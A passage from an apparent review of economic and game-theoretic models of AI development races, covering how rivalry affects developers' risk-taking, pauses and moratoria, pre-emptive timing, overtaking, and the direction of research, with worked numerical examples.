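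Suppose the leader has reached the second of three levels of knowledge and the laggard only the first. In one of the draft's examples, the laggard can use a basic version with an 11 per cent chance of disaster. If it catches up, it can use an equally capable version with a 1 per cent chance, because it will then know more than that version requires. A close race can therefore be safer than an uneven one. In Armstrong's model, this never happens between two teams whose capabilities are public, because the laggard knows that the leader will keep it from winning. In the draft's model, the laggard has some chance of winning in any period if it takes the risk, and it can also hope to win safely later if it draws level.

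According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile laggard, or one whose basic version works poorly, does not use a risky version unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard whose basic version works fairly well uses a risky one immediately. The leader may then take more risks itself to end the race before its rival causes a disaster.

Making the technology safer can also backfire. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states use the most powerful version they can whenever its chance of disaster is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard can hold off. Above 20 per cent, the leader can too, and if the laggard catches up they both use a weaker version. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster, because states would start using a technology they had previously left alone. Reducing the risk would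 still help if it fell to almost nothing, or if the states were already using the most powerful version.

This result complicates the case for sharing safety research, since a partial improvement might be worse than none. It also implies that a third country could make the world safer by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues caution against applying this too generally. They suggest that reducing enmity, which never increases the risk in their model, may be more effective.

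### Racing towards a catastrophe that everyone would share

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a simpler model that separates fear of the technology from fear of losing the race. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose whether to accelerate AGI development or keep to a baseline pace. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added risk of catastrophe. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, where *x* is below one half.

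A country that accelerates while its rival holds back raises its chance of coming first from one half to 1 − *x*. It gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss, and a coordination game like the stag hunt if the loss is larger. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 12, so a loss of 8 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a loss of 20 produces a coordination game.

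A country that is sure its rival will accelerate should do the same however large *c* is, since it will bear the cost anyway. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p*, accelerating brings an expected gain of 12 and an expected extra cost of *pc*. It should therefore hold back only if *p* is above 60 per cent when *c* is 20, or above 6 per cent when *c* is 200. The more a country fears the technology, the less it needs to trust its rival in order to hold back, but it always needs some trust. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China would need ways to verify each other's restraint even if both thought racing too dangerous.

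In another version of the model, the countries choose again each round until one reaches AGI. Each can then threaten to race from the next round on if the other breaks an agreement. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, because a country that reaches AGI while cheating can no longer be punished.

The risk of a shared catastrophe can even lead firms to race for a prize they expect to regret winning. For example, five equally matched firms might compete for a prize of 10, with a 20 per cent chance that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe costing every firm 100. The winner can expect 8 from the prize and a loss of 20 from the risk of catastrophe, or −12 overall. But a firm that drops out while the others continue can expect −20, so it does better by staying in. If all five dropped out, each would get 0.

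In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a critical number, every firm races even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a firm will suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate". This would explain how the heads of AI companies can sincerely warn of disaster while spending billions on development. It would also give them a selfish reason to want regulation, since a rule that binds every firm relieves the pressure on each to race.

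The effect of limiting computing power depends on the number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that they reduce the risk of catastrophe when the number of firms is below the critical number and increase it above that number. With few firms, extra resources can increase safety as well as speed. A government could therefore do better by allowing mergers and then supporting the remaining firms than by rationing chips. A cautious public project could also help. One firm's credible commitment to go slowly could help too, because its rivals would also slow down, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the commitment would not change their behaviour.

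The finding that more competitors make things worse does not hold in every model. In Polborn's own earlier model (2025), the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and additional ones reduce recklessness. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. In Armstrong's model, more competitors can make things better or worse, depending on what the teams know. Approving a merger on the basis of any one of these models would therefore be a considerable risk for a regulator.

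### When stopping is in a state's own interest

Two recent models lead to opposite conclusions about whether fear of catastrophe can stop a race between states. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), this fear has no effect. Each player chooses between moving first and letting a rival do so, and if a catastrophe would hurt everyone equally in either case, the harm cancels out of the comparison. Players may therefore race even when they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed AGI. The paper calls the conditions under which this happens a "suicide region".

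In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose either to race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or to pause and make the technology safe. A catastrophe can be much worse for a state than losing to its rival.

A simplified version of their model shows where the disagreement comes from. Two evenly matched states each value a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 0 and a catastrophe at −*C*. Racing against a rival that also races is worth 0.85/2 − 0.15*C*, or 0.425 − 0.15*C*. If a state that pauses is certain to lose to one that races, pausing against that rival is worth −0.15*C*. The catastrophe term cancels, as in the pre-emption model, so racing is better by 0.425 however large *C* is.

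Now suppose that a pausing state still has a 30 per cent chance of winning, perhaps because nobody knows how to build superintelligence and the racing state may be taking the wrong approach. Pausing against a racing rival is then worth 0.3 − 0.105*C*. If *C* is above about 2.8, each state does better to pause whatever the other does. If *C* is between 0.9 and 2.8, each does better to pause only if the other pauses too, and below 0.9 both race. So fear of catastrophe can lead a state to pause only if pausing makes a catastrophe less likely.

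Roussel and colleagues find that moderate uncertainty about whether a sprint would succeed makes a pause rational in more cases. They also describe a situation where a leader pauses because it can probably win anyway, while a laggard races because it has no other chance of winning. A moratorium that suited the leader would then fail because the laggard would keep racing.

The 15 per cent risk is their own estimate, based on surveys including one in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Their assumption that a pause removes the risk completely is more doubtful, because a state could wait for years and still not know how to control the system. They admit that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but argue that it is growing as people become more worried. Much of their evidence is open letters and opinion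 polls, such as one in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe, but a government's private estimate of *C* may be quite different. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 organised a call to prohibit superintelligence.

A pause can be temporary if safety research gradually raises the level of capability that is safe. Fudenberg and Koh model this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where two firms can adjust their speed at every moment. Above the safe level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Equally advanced firms can both pause if they are only slightly above the safe level, but they race if they are far above it. Each further step adds no more danger than the last, so firms already far above the safe level have less to gain by stopping. This suggests that firms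 should agree on a pause early. Faster safety research is no substitute for such an agreement, because in one version of the model the firms may still race even if safety improves almost as fast as the technology can.

According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make such pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. This differs from Armstrong's finding that ignorance is safest because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how reckless to be. Firms that have agreed to pause also need information to check that nobody has secretly restarted. An inspector who could confirm that a firm had stopped training new models, without revealing how good its existing ones were, would provide much of the benefit of disclosure with less risk of encouraging recklessness.

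### The assumptions that decide the result

Most of these models assume that someone will eventually build AGI. In RAND's model, exactly one country gets it, so a country that holds back can affect only who wins and how dangerously. If AGI might never arrive by the present route, a government that waits risks less, and one that races may suffer the harms of haste for nothing. Abraham and colleagues list the assumption that AGI will arrive among those they would like to relax. Their repeated game also makes AGI equally likely to arrive in every round, whereas governments that saw it getting closer would be increasingly tempted to cheat.

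The models also assume that one competitor wins and that winning is worth much more than coming second. In the RAND example, the gain from accelerating was 12 because the winner got 60 more than the loser. If fast-following or nuclear deterrence cut that difference to 30, the gain would fall to 6, below the cost of 8, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game. Someone who accepts James Fearon's doubts about a decisive advantage should therefore expect restraint to be easier than someone who accepts Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast, even if they agree about the risk of disaster. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that there may even be an advantage in coming second, in which case the race as they describe it would disappear.

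Another common assumption is that safety always slows development. This is plausible for a long series of tests before release, but less so for work that makes a system more reliable, since customers and armies want systems that follow instructions. An accident can also slow a developer down, and Abraham and colleagues mention that a reckless country might lose its lead because of a public backlash. To the extent that precautions make up for the time they take, the leader in Armstrong's model could be safer than Δ/*e* without giving the laggard a chance to overtake. But a developer would take those precautions without any agreement, so the models are still useful for the precautions that do slow it down.

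Finally, it matters who suffers from a disaster. If only the developer that causes it suffers, a developer can protect itself by being careful. If everyone shares the loss, a careful developer is still exposed to its rivals' mistakes, and may conclude that its own caution is pointless or that it had better win before somebody worse does. Stafford and colleagues find that their main results hold when only the reckless state suffers, except that states no longer have this second motive for hurrying. Some states may also have more to lose than others, which Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest is more typical of democracies. They show that a state with a great deal to lose will take fewer precautions when competing with a rival that has less to lose than when competing with one like itself.

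## Models of early starts and overtaking

Competition affects when a programme begins as well as how careful it is. Since the early 1980s, economists have modelled firms racing for a patent or choosing when to adopt a new machine. These models leave out accidents, so the harm from haste is money spent on an approach that fails or on work that duplicates a rival's. They help explain how long it makes sense for a competitor to wait, and whether one that has fallen behind will keep going.

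### What a rival does to the value of waiting

Suppose a programme costs a government 60 and has a 0.4 probability that its technical approach will work, in which case it brings the government 200. Starting now is worth 0.4 × 200 − 60, or 20. If the government waits for a decisive test of the approach, it spends the 60 only if the test succeeds, so waiting is worth 0.4 × (200 − 60), or 56. The option value of waiting is the difference, 36, which comes from avoiding a loss of 60 six times in ten.

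If a rival takes the prize during the wait with probability *q*, waiting is worth only 56(1 − *q*), so starting now is better once *q* exceeds about 0.64. This assumes that starting now secures the prize if the approach works, whereas a real head start only improves the odds. If starting now would beat the rival nine times in ten, it is worth 0.9 × 80 − 60, or 12, and *q* has to exceed 0.79. If it would beat the rival only seven times in ten, it loses 4 on average, and the government should not start now however close the rival is.

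A rival that relies on the same approach can win only if the approach works, so *q* should be the rival's chance of winning if the approach works, rather than its overall chance. If the approach has a 40 per cent chance of working, an overall chance of 26 per cent that the rival succeeds during the wait gives a *q* of 0.26/0.4, or 0.65, which is enough to justify an immediate start.

The same calculation shows how much confidence in the approach would justify starting without the test. If the approach works with probability *p*, starting now is worth 200*p* − 60 and waiting is worth 140*p*(1 − *q*), so starting now is better if *p* is above 60/(60 + 140*q*).

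| Chance that a rival wins during the wait | Confidence needed to start at once |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 25% | 63% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 75% | 36% |
| 100% | 30% |

A free and decisive test is always worth waiting for if the government has no rival, but if a rival is certain to win during the wait, the government should start as soon as it expects to break even.

Real tests of a new technology are seldom decisive. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) describes a model by Richard Jensen in which a firm receives a series of favourable and unfavourable signals about a technology and adopts it once its confidence reaches a threshold. The firm may still adopt a bad technology if it started out too optimistic or if the early signals were misleading. In a later version, firms that can gather more information learn faster but also demand stronger evidence, so they tend to adopt later.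 Hoppe concludes that doubt about a technology's value can make a firm more or less willing to adopt it now, but that the chance to learn more always gives it a reason to delay.

### Why the first mover moves too soon

A government cannot treat *q* as fixed if its rival is making the same calculation. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models two firms that can each adopt a technology whose cost falls over time. The first to adopt earns extra profit until the other follows. The figures below are invented and assume that the second firm always adopts at the date that suits it best.

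| Year of first adoption | First adopter gets | Second adopter gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 42 | 30 |
| 5 | 50 | 30 |

A firm that was sure of going first would choose year 5. But if its rival expects this, the rival will adopt slightly earlier and get nearly 50 instead of 30. The firm will then want to go earlier still, and so on back to year 3, when going first is no better than going second. One firm adopts then, the other waits, and both get 30, so they have lost the advantage of 20 that made them hurry. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, call such entry "excessively" early, because a firm without a rival would have waited much longer.

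In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, firms can act at any moment. *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) shows that the same rush occurs if firms can act only on set dates, provided the dates are close together and the firms behave alike. The rush does not occur if each firm has to commit to an adoption date at the outset. In Jennifer Reinganum's model of this kind, which Hoppe also describes, the first adopter keeps its advantage.

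Two firms can sometimes avoid the rush without any such commitment. Suppose each would get 55 if they adopted together in year 8. Neither would gain by breaking away, since going alone brings at most 50. If adopting together brought 45, one firm would want to break away in year 5 and the rush would start again. Fudenberg and Tirole find that late adoption is possible if the gain from pre-emption is small enough. They also find that competition among more than two firms does not generally equalise payoffs.

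Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, applies similar reasoning to research. She notes that if the first of two equal firms to invest takes everything, competition eliminates the option value of waiting, and the firms invest as soon as investing is barely profitable. In her own model, a firm that starts research makes the discovery at a random time, so a rival that starts later can still win, which preserves some of the value of waiting.

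In Weeds's model, two competing firms may even wait longer than a single firm would, because each knows that if it starts, the other will follow at once and both will be paying for a race. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one of them sprints. A quiet period may therefore mean only that nobody wants to start the race, and spending can surge without a new scientific discovery. A government that announced a crash AI programme might bring forward its rival's programme as well as its own.

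### When a tiny lead ends the race

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues describe conditions in which even the smallest head start makes the trailing firm in a race give up. Firms A and B do research at the same fixed pace, and the more experience a firm has, the more likely it is to make the discovery at any given moment. A starts slightly before B. The patent is worth enough to cover the cost of one firm's research, but if both firms continue until one makes the discovery, each can expect to lose money.

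B then gives up immediately, even if A started only a day earlier and B would have had almost as good a chance of making the discovery first. Both firms lose money at first, when a discovery is unlikely, but a firm with enough experience can expect to profit from then on even if its rival continues. A reaches that point first and will then certainly stay, so B will have to leave. B can foresee this and has no reason to spend anything in the meantime.

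The starting dates are fixed in this model, but the result suggests a strong motive for starting early, since a firm that is first by a day faces no competition at all. This depends on three conditions:

- The leader must be sure of keeping its lead in experience.
- Neither firm can bind itself to continue. If B could commit itself to staying whatever happened, A might be the one to leave.
- The prize must be too small for two. If both firms could expect a profit from continuing to the end, neither would leave.

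The last condition is doubtful for AI. A government that thinks AGI is worth almost any sacrifice will not give up because its rival is a day or even a year ahead.

### How a laggard can overtake

A firm that is behind has more reason to stay in the race if research has several stages. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a race in which firms must make a preliminary invention before they can work on a patentable design. In their simplest case, experience does not help within a stage, so a late starter can get lucky and finish the preliminary invention first.

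For example, suppose the patent is worth 100. A firm working alone on the design needs two years on average and spends 10 a year, so it can expect to gain 80. If both firms reach the design stage, each can expect to gain 40, half the prize minus a year's costs. The preliminary invention takes a lone firm five years on average and costs 14 a year.

If A finishes the preliminary invention while B is still working on it, B should leave, because each further year would cost B 14 for about a one in five chance of reaching a design stage worth 40. But until one of them succeeds, both should stay. The first success takes two and a half years on average, so each firm expects to pay 35 for an even chance of 80, an expected gain of 5. If both insisted on continuing until one had the patent, each would expect to lose 5. Two firms can therefore have reason to compete for a prize that is too small for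 both to expect a profit if neither leaves early.

If experience does help with the preliminary invention, the laggard may give up at the start, leave after a certain time, or stay until its rival succeeds. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) mentions two models in which Christopher Harris and John Vickers found a similar contrast. The laggard quit as soon as its rival was ahead when the firms took turns to make steps towards a finish line, but not when nobody knew how long each step would take.

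If AGI needs a breakthrough beyond today's large language models, a developer that is behind could still take the lead by making that breakthrough first. The section on AI developers covers how often the lead among AI models has changed hands.

### Catching up unseen

A firm that is behind can also overtake without luck if its rival learns of its progress too late. In another model by Fudenberg and colleagues, each firm must complete a fixed number of steps. In every period, it can take one step, take two at more than twice the cost, or do nothing. It learns what its rival did only after the period ends. If both finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins. If they have gone equally far, each has an even chance of winning.

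Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 8 and two cost 20. A needs one more step and B needs two. If B were certain to quit, A would take one step, but B could then tie by taking two. If B were certain to take two, A would also take two and win. In equilibrium, both therefore choose at random: A takes two steps 60 per cent of the time and one step otherwise, while B takes two steps 24 per cent of the time and otherwise quits. B's expected gain from trying is zero, since it pays 20 for a 40 per cent chance of a tie worth 50. If B were two or more steps behind, it would always quit.

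Competition is most intense when the firms are level. If both are four steps from finishing, each takes two steps at a time and spends 40 in total for an even chance of winning 100, an expected gain of 10. One firm working alone would take twice as long but spend only 32 and gain 68. With a larger prize, level firms start to hurry when they have more steps left. Fudenberg and colleagues regard the extra competition as wasteful unless an earlier discovery is worth the additional cost.

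Better monitoring reduces the scope for overtaking. If firms learn of each other's moves in half the time, the largest gap at which a laggard still competes also halves. If they can watch each other continuously, any lead is again enough to make the laggard quit. Secrecy about AI projects could therefore keep laggards in a race they would leave if they knew the leader could monitor their progress.

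However, secrecy can also make competitors wait longer before claiming the prize. Hopenhayn and Squintani model two firms that improve an invention at random intervals. A firm that waits may have a better invention to patent, but its rival may file first. If progress is public, each firm fears that the other is about to file, so it is willing to patent a poorer invention. This makes the other more afraid, and it lowers its own standard in turn. If progress is secret, neither firm can tell whether its rival is close to filing, so this fear is weaker.

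The firms still become less patient over time, because a rival that has not yet filed has had longer to improve its invention. If neither firm's reward depends on the other's progress, they also file earlier than they would if they shared the proceeds. A stronger patent makes today's invention more valuable, but it also increases the gain from waiting for a better one. When research is costly, the second effect can be larger, so a stronger patent can delay filing.

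An AI developer has a similar choice between releasing a model now and spending another month improving it. If it hears that a rival's model is nearly ready, it may release its own in a worse state than it otherwise would have.

### When results arrive late

Even without secrecy, competitors may have to act on old information because research takes time to produce results. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) gives the example of the search for planets around other stars. Several teams began looking in the 1970s. A student who considered joining the search in the early 1980s would have had to worry that there were no such planets, or that another team was about to find one. Michel Mayor began to develop a new instrument in 1990, and Didier Queloz began his doctorate with him in 1992. By then, a decade of failure had made the planets seem less likely to exist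 but had also discouraged competitors. Mayor and Queloz found the first one in 1995.

In the model, investors arrive one after another and decide how much to spend on a method that may not work. Results come after a fixed delay, and only the first success earns anything. Without the delay, investors would spend as much as they could until repeated failure lowered their confidence to a threshold, then stop for good. If the delay is long enough, they stop and start again.

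In one example, results take one unit of time, say a year, and investors begin with 40 per cent confidence in the method. The formulas of Klein and colleagues imply that these investors spend at the full rate for nearly six months and then stop completely. No attempt has failed yet, but they stop because so many are under way that a new investor would probably be too late. After a year, the earliest attempts turn out to have failed, the risk of being beaten drops, and spending resumes at about 40 per cent of the full rate, with further pauses later. Investors who begin with 90 per cent confidence gradually spend less but never stop completely.

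Competing investors spend prematurely, but if no success comes, they spend the same total as a funding agency that controlled all the investment would. The agency would wait for some results before spending more. The model also suggests that a pause in spending on an AI method would not prove that investors had lost faith in it.

### Why uncertainty both delays and sustains a race

Uncertainty about whether an approach works raises the value of waiting for a test. A programme that cost 60 and was certain to bring 80 would be worth 20, the same as the one in the opening example, but a test would add nothing. If the programme instead had a 0.2 chance of bringing 400, starting immediately would still be worth 20, while waiting for the test would be worth 0.2 × (400 − 60), or 68, if the prize were still available. An immediate start would be justified only if the chance of losing the prize during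 the wait exceeded 71 per cent, compared with 64 per cent in the opening example.

Uncertainty also makes waiting more dangerous by keeping laggards in the race, since a lucky result or a new stage may let them overtake. Suppose the government in the opening example has two rivals, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of taking the prize during the wait. The chance that at least one does so is 51 per cent, and the government should wait. A third such rival raises the chance to 66 per cent, and the government should start at once. Doubt about the route can therefore lead a government to start early if it persuades one more laggard to stay, even though none of the existing rivals has come closer to the prize.

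Which effect is stronger depends on what the competitors are unsure about. A government gains by waiting only if it will learn something in the meantime, for instance whether a method works. It can also pay for research that settles that question sooner. In the opening example, a decisive test would be worth up to 36 if there were no rival. If the only doubt is how many years a discovery will take, waiting may teach the government nothing, although the same doubt gives laggards some hope. The next section covers competitors with several approaches to choose from.

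### If nobody knows what the prize is worth

The result that a tiny lead ends the race requires a fixed prize whose value both firms know. The leader stays because it knows that the race cannot support two firms and that the laggard knows this too. But if the leader values the prize at 100 and the laggard values it at 500, the laggard may continue and the leader may leave. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that when firms do not know each other's payoffs, the more efficient or more motivated firm will outlast the other. If neither knows what the prize is worth, the survivor may be the firm that overestimates it most. This is a serious problem in applying the model to AI, where estimates of the prize differ widely.

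The rush to adopt in Fudenberg and Tirole's model also depends on known payoffs, since each firm has to work out when its rival would move. In the model of Klein and colleagues, it is uncertain whether success is possible, but the reward for success is fixed. In Weeds's model, the value of the patent rises and falls, though both firms can see its current value. Hopenhayn and Squintani let each firm's reward grow with its own progress, which its rival cannot see. Rivals can therefore erode the value of waiting even when the prize is not fixed, but exactly when a firm starts or gives up depends on what it thinks the prize is worth.

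Whether coming first is better than coming second matters even more. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022), in *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, model firms that benefit from an earlier entrant's actions. Each hopes the other will go first, and they enter too late instead of too early. If the government in the opening example could copy a successful rival and still gain 25 after costs, and both relied on the same approach, an immediate start would be better only once *q* exceeded about 0.78, instead of 0.64. If copying brought a gain of more than 50, an immediate start would always be premature, because waiting would be worth more than 0.4 × 50, or 20, even with a rival sure to win whenever the approach works.

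## Models of research sent down the wrong path

Competitors in a race also have to choose what to work on. In most of the models described so far, everyone works on the same project, so haste can waste money or cause an accident but cannot lead anyone to the wrong invention. In economists' models where researchers can choose between projects, competitors may race for the easy ones, crowd into the most promising ones, hide their dead ends, or all neglect the same alternatives. Under other conditions, rivalry improves their choices.

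### A quick project and a deep one

This example uses invented figures. Two researchers, A and B, can each work on a quick project or a deep one. The quick project is worth 70 and has a 0.8 chance of success. The deep project is worth 130 and has a 0.5 chance, but it takes longer, and a researcher who succeeds at the quick project takes the whole prize. If both researchers succeed at the same project, each is equally likely to have finished first.

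A researcher working alone picks the deep project because its expected payoff is 0.5 × 130, or 65, compared with 0.8 × 70, or 56, for the quick one. The table gives the expected payoffs for two researchers, with A's listed first.

| | B chooses quick | B chooses deep |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses quick** | 33.6, 33.6 | 56, 13 |
| **A chooses deep** | 13, 56 | 48.75, 48.75 |

If both researchers choose the deep project, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and their combined expected value is 97.5, or 48.75 each. But A would then do better by switching to the quick project, which has an expected value of 56. If B has chosen quick, A gains from the deep project only when B fails and A succeeds, which happens one time in ten. A can then expect 13 from deep and 33.6 from quick. Quick is therefore better whatever the rival does, so both researchers choose it, and their combined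 expected value falls from 97.5 to 67.2.

The researchers face a prisoner's dilemma in choosing what to invent. Both projects are misdirected as defined earlier, since each researcher would have chosen differently without the race. An outsider might not notice the misdirection, because the chance that at least one of them succeeds has risen from 75 to 96 per cent.

### Racing for the easy project

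Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, built a general model of how firms choose research projects. Firms in the model race to make easy but less valuable discoveries, but they also favour difficult inventions when these let them keep a larger share of the value to society. Competition can therefore make research too cautious or too ambitious, depending on which motive is stronger.

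Patents and prizes may produce the right amount of research and still leave it pointing in the wrong direction. Bryan and Lemus show that a policy can correct the direction only if it accounts for inventions that firms could have made but did not. In the illustration, a bonus of 20 for a deep success would be just enough to keep A on the deep project if B was on it too. To set that bonus, a sponsor would have to know the odds and value of a discovery that nobody has made. Even then, the bonus would not help if A expected B to choose the quick project, because the deep project would still be worth only 15 to A. Bryan and Lemus went further in an earlier abstract, reproduced by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), warning that patents and prizes "may even generate lower welfare than laissez faire".

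Research could be sent down the wrong path because a larger prize attracts more competitors. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) gives the example of a vaccine worth 10 and a drug worth 6. Whichever is invented second loses half its value, since vaccinated people need less treatment and a good treatment reduces the need for a vaccine. Together they are worth 13 if the vaccine is invented first and 11 if the drug is.

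Suppose the drug is twice as easy to find and the firms don't mind waiting. The model's formulas then imply that two firms can both stay with the vaccine, since each can expect 6.5 from staying and about 6.2 from switching to the drug. With four firms, each can expect 3.25 from staying and 3.35 from switching, so they will not all stay. After the first discovery, every firm turns to the remaining project and has an equal chance of completing it. With more firms, each can expect less from that second discovery and so cares more about making the first.

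If the number of researchers were fixed, a larger prize would not change which project they choose. Doubling every payoff in the table above would leave the quick project better by the same proportion. But suppose entering the race costs 40, and researchers decide whether to enter before they choose a project. One researcher can enter, work on the deep project and expect a profit of 25. A second stays out, because two competitors would both choose the quick project and get 33.6 each, which is less than the cost of entry.

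If the payoffs rise by half, to 105 and 195, two competitors can expect 50.4 each before costs, so the second researcher enters as well. Research spending doubles from 40 to 80, while the chance of the deep discovery falls from 50 per cent to zero. After costs, the two can expect 20.8 between them, less than the lone researcher expected when the payoffs were smaller.

Bryan and colleagues point out that society would want the opposite. Many researchers working together can finish even a difficult project quickly, so it makes sense to start with the most valuable one. They also show that a large enough increase in the prize attracts more firms than is efficient. In a related model, from *The Effect of Competition on R&D Portfolio Investments* (2012), competing firms spend a larger share of their budgets on projects for mature markets, and that share grows with the number of rivals. The section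 on statistics gives measurements from Covid-19 research and structural biology.

These results suggest a danger in talking up the value of winning an AI race. If a government persuades more companies that AGI is worth a fortune, they may do more research but put less of it into slower methods that would produce a better system.

### Crowding into the most promising area

Racing to solve easy problems leaves too few researchers on the valuable ones, but Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, describe a market that can put too many researchers on valuable problems. They assume that a fixed number of researchers choose among problems of different value, and that everyone working on the same problem has an equal chance of winning the reward. An extra researcher makes a solution more likely, but part of his expected reward comes from reducing what the others can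 expect to win.

For example, suppose there are ten researchers and one "hot" problem worth 60, which three people can certainly solve. Anyone who works on something else produces 10. The total is highest, at 130, when three people work on the hot problem and seven work elsewhere. But a fourth person on the hot problem could expect 15 instead of 10, and a fifth could expect 12. People keep joining until there are six, each expecting 10. The total is then 100, the same as if the hot problem had never existed. Hopenhayn and Squintani find the same result in their full model, where competition reduces the value of all research to what it would be if everyone worked on the least valuable problem that anyone solves.

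Researchers in their model also tackle good problems too soon. In one example, two researchers have two periods to work on two problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. In each period, a researcher working alone on a problem solves it with probability 3/8, and two working together solve it with probability 1/2. If there were only one period, the expected total would be 1.5 whether they worked together on the better problem or took one each.

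With two periods, it is better for the researchers to start on separate problems, which gives an expected total of about 2.55, compared with 2.50 if both begin with the better problem. If the better problem remains unsolved after the first period, both can work on it in the second, so less is lost by leaving it for later. But a researcher whose rival has chosen the better problem can expect 1.25 from joining in and only 0.90 from taking the other one, because half the benefit of leaving a good problem for later would go to the rival.

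The loss in this example is only 2 per cent. In a larger version where researchers cannot move to new problems, Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that the best allocation could be worth up to about 20 per cent more than the competitive one. They expect larger losses when researchers can move, partly because each success forces the losers to spend resources starting on another problem. The crowding occurs because nobody owns the unsolved problem, and patents do not fix this because they give rights only to solutions.

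Researchers neglect valuable projects in Bryan and Lemus's model and overcrowd them in Hopenhayn and Squintani's, for two reasons. First, Hopenhayn and Squintani define a hot area by its expected return per researcher, so an easy problem of modest value can be hot too. Second, Bryan and Lemus assume that researchers do not duplicate each other's efforts and can switch projects freely. Under those assumptions, it is best to put everyone on one project at a time, and the most valuable project cannot be overcrowded. Whether too many AI researchers are working on large language models therefore depends on how much the last thousand to join add, which cannot be judged from the field's popularity.

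### Hiding dead ends

Researchers can waste effort even on a well-chosen project if they do not know that someone else has already found it hopeless. In *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (2013), Akcigit and Liu study two firms that begin on a risky line of research, which may be a dead end, and can switch to a safe but less valuable one. Each firm can see its rival's successes but not its rival's failures or current work.

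A firm that discovers a dead end keeps quiet and switches to the safe line of research, which it has to itself while its rival wastes time on the risky one. Akcigit and Liu estimate the loss with figures based roughly on the pharmaceutical industry. The firms spend an average of 14.9 years of research and $499 million for each successful risky drug. If they shared their failures, they would need 11 years and $382 million.

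Silence also makes firms give up too early. If a firm has heard nothing from its rival, the rival may still be searching, or it may have found a dead end and moved on. Suppose a firm starts with confidence *µ* that the risky line is good, and its rival gets results at rate *λ*. After time *t* without news, its confidence has dropped to

*µ* / (1 + (1 − *µ*)*λt*).

In the drug example, the slower firm starts with about 17 per cent confidence in the risky line, and its rival gets results at a rate of 6.5 per cent a month. After three years of silence from the rival, the slower firm's confidence has fallen to about 6 per cent and it switches to the safe line, even if neither firm has found anything wrong with the risky one. The faster firm stays until it gets a result, because it learns less from its slower rival's silence.

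In an example from Akcigit and Liu, firms conceal their dead ends even when the safe line would bring a net return of only $1. The resulting loss is $19.3 million, or 12 per cent of what the two firms could have achieved together. This figure depends on firms getting no reward for disclosure. Paying the slower firm 50 cents and the faster one 20 cents would be enough to make them report failures. With a net return of $10 million, the payments would have to be $4.7 million and $1.8 million. The firms would also have to be able to prove that a failure was real, and Akcigit and Liu do not claim that their scheme is practical.

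A planner in this model would keep both firms on the risky line until one of them had a result, then tell both the result. Two firms can therefore work on the same line without a problem, as long as they share what they learn. Akcigit and Liu mention the Polymath Project, in which 27 mathematicians worked in public on an unsolved problem and solved a more general form of it in 37 days. Participants could see which ideas had failed and did not have to try them again.

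Armstrong and colleagues found that teams ignorant of each other's progress took fewer risks, but such teams may also spend years on methods that a rival has already abandoned. The safety models left out this drawback of secrecy. Competitors could avoid some of the waste by publishing only their failures. This would help a rival less than publishing successes would, but it would still save the rival time.

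### Neglecting the same alternatives

Researchers may also leave too many approaches untried. *Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2010) considers technologies that people will need later but that inventors cannot sell yet. An inventor who improves the petrol car profits at once, while one who improves the electric car has to wait for demand to shift, and by then somebody else may have produced a better version and taken the profit.

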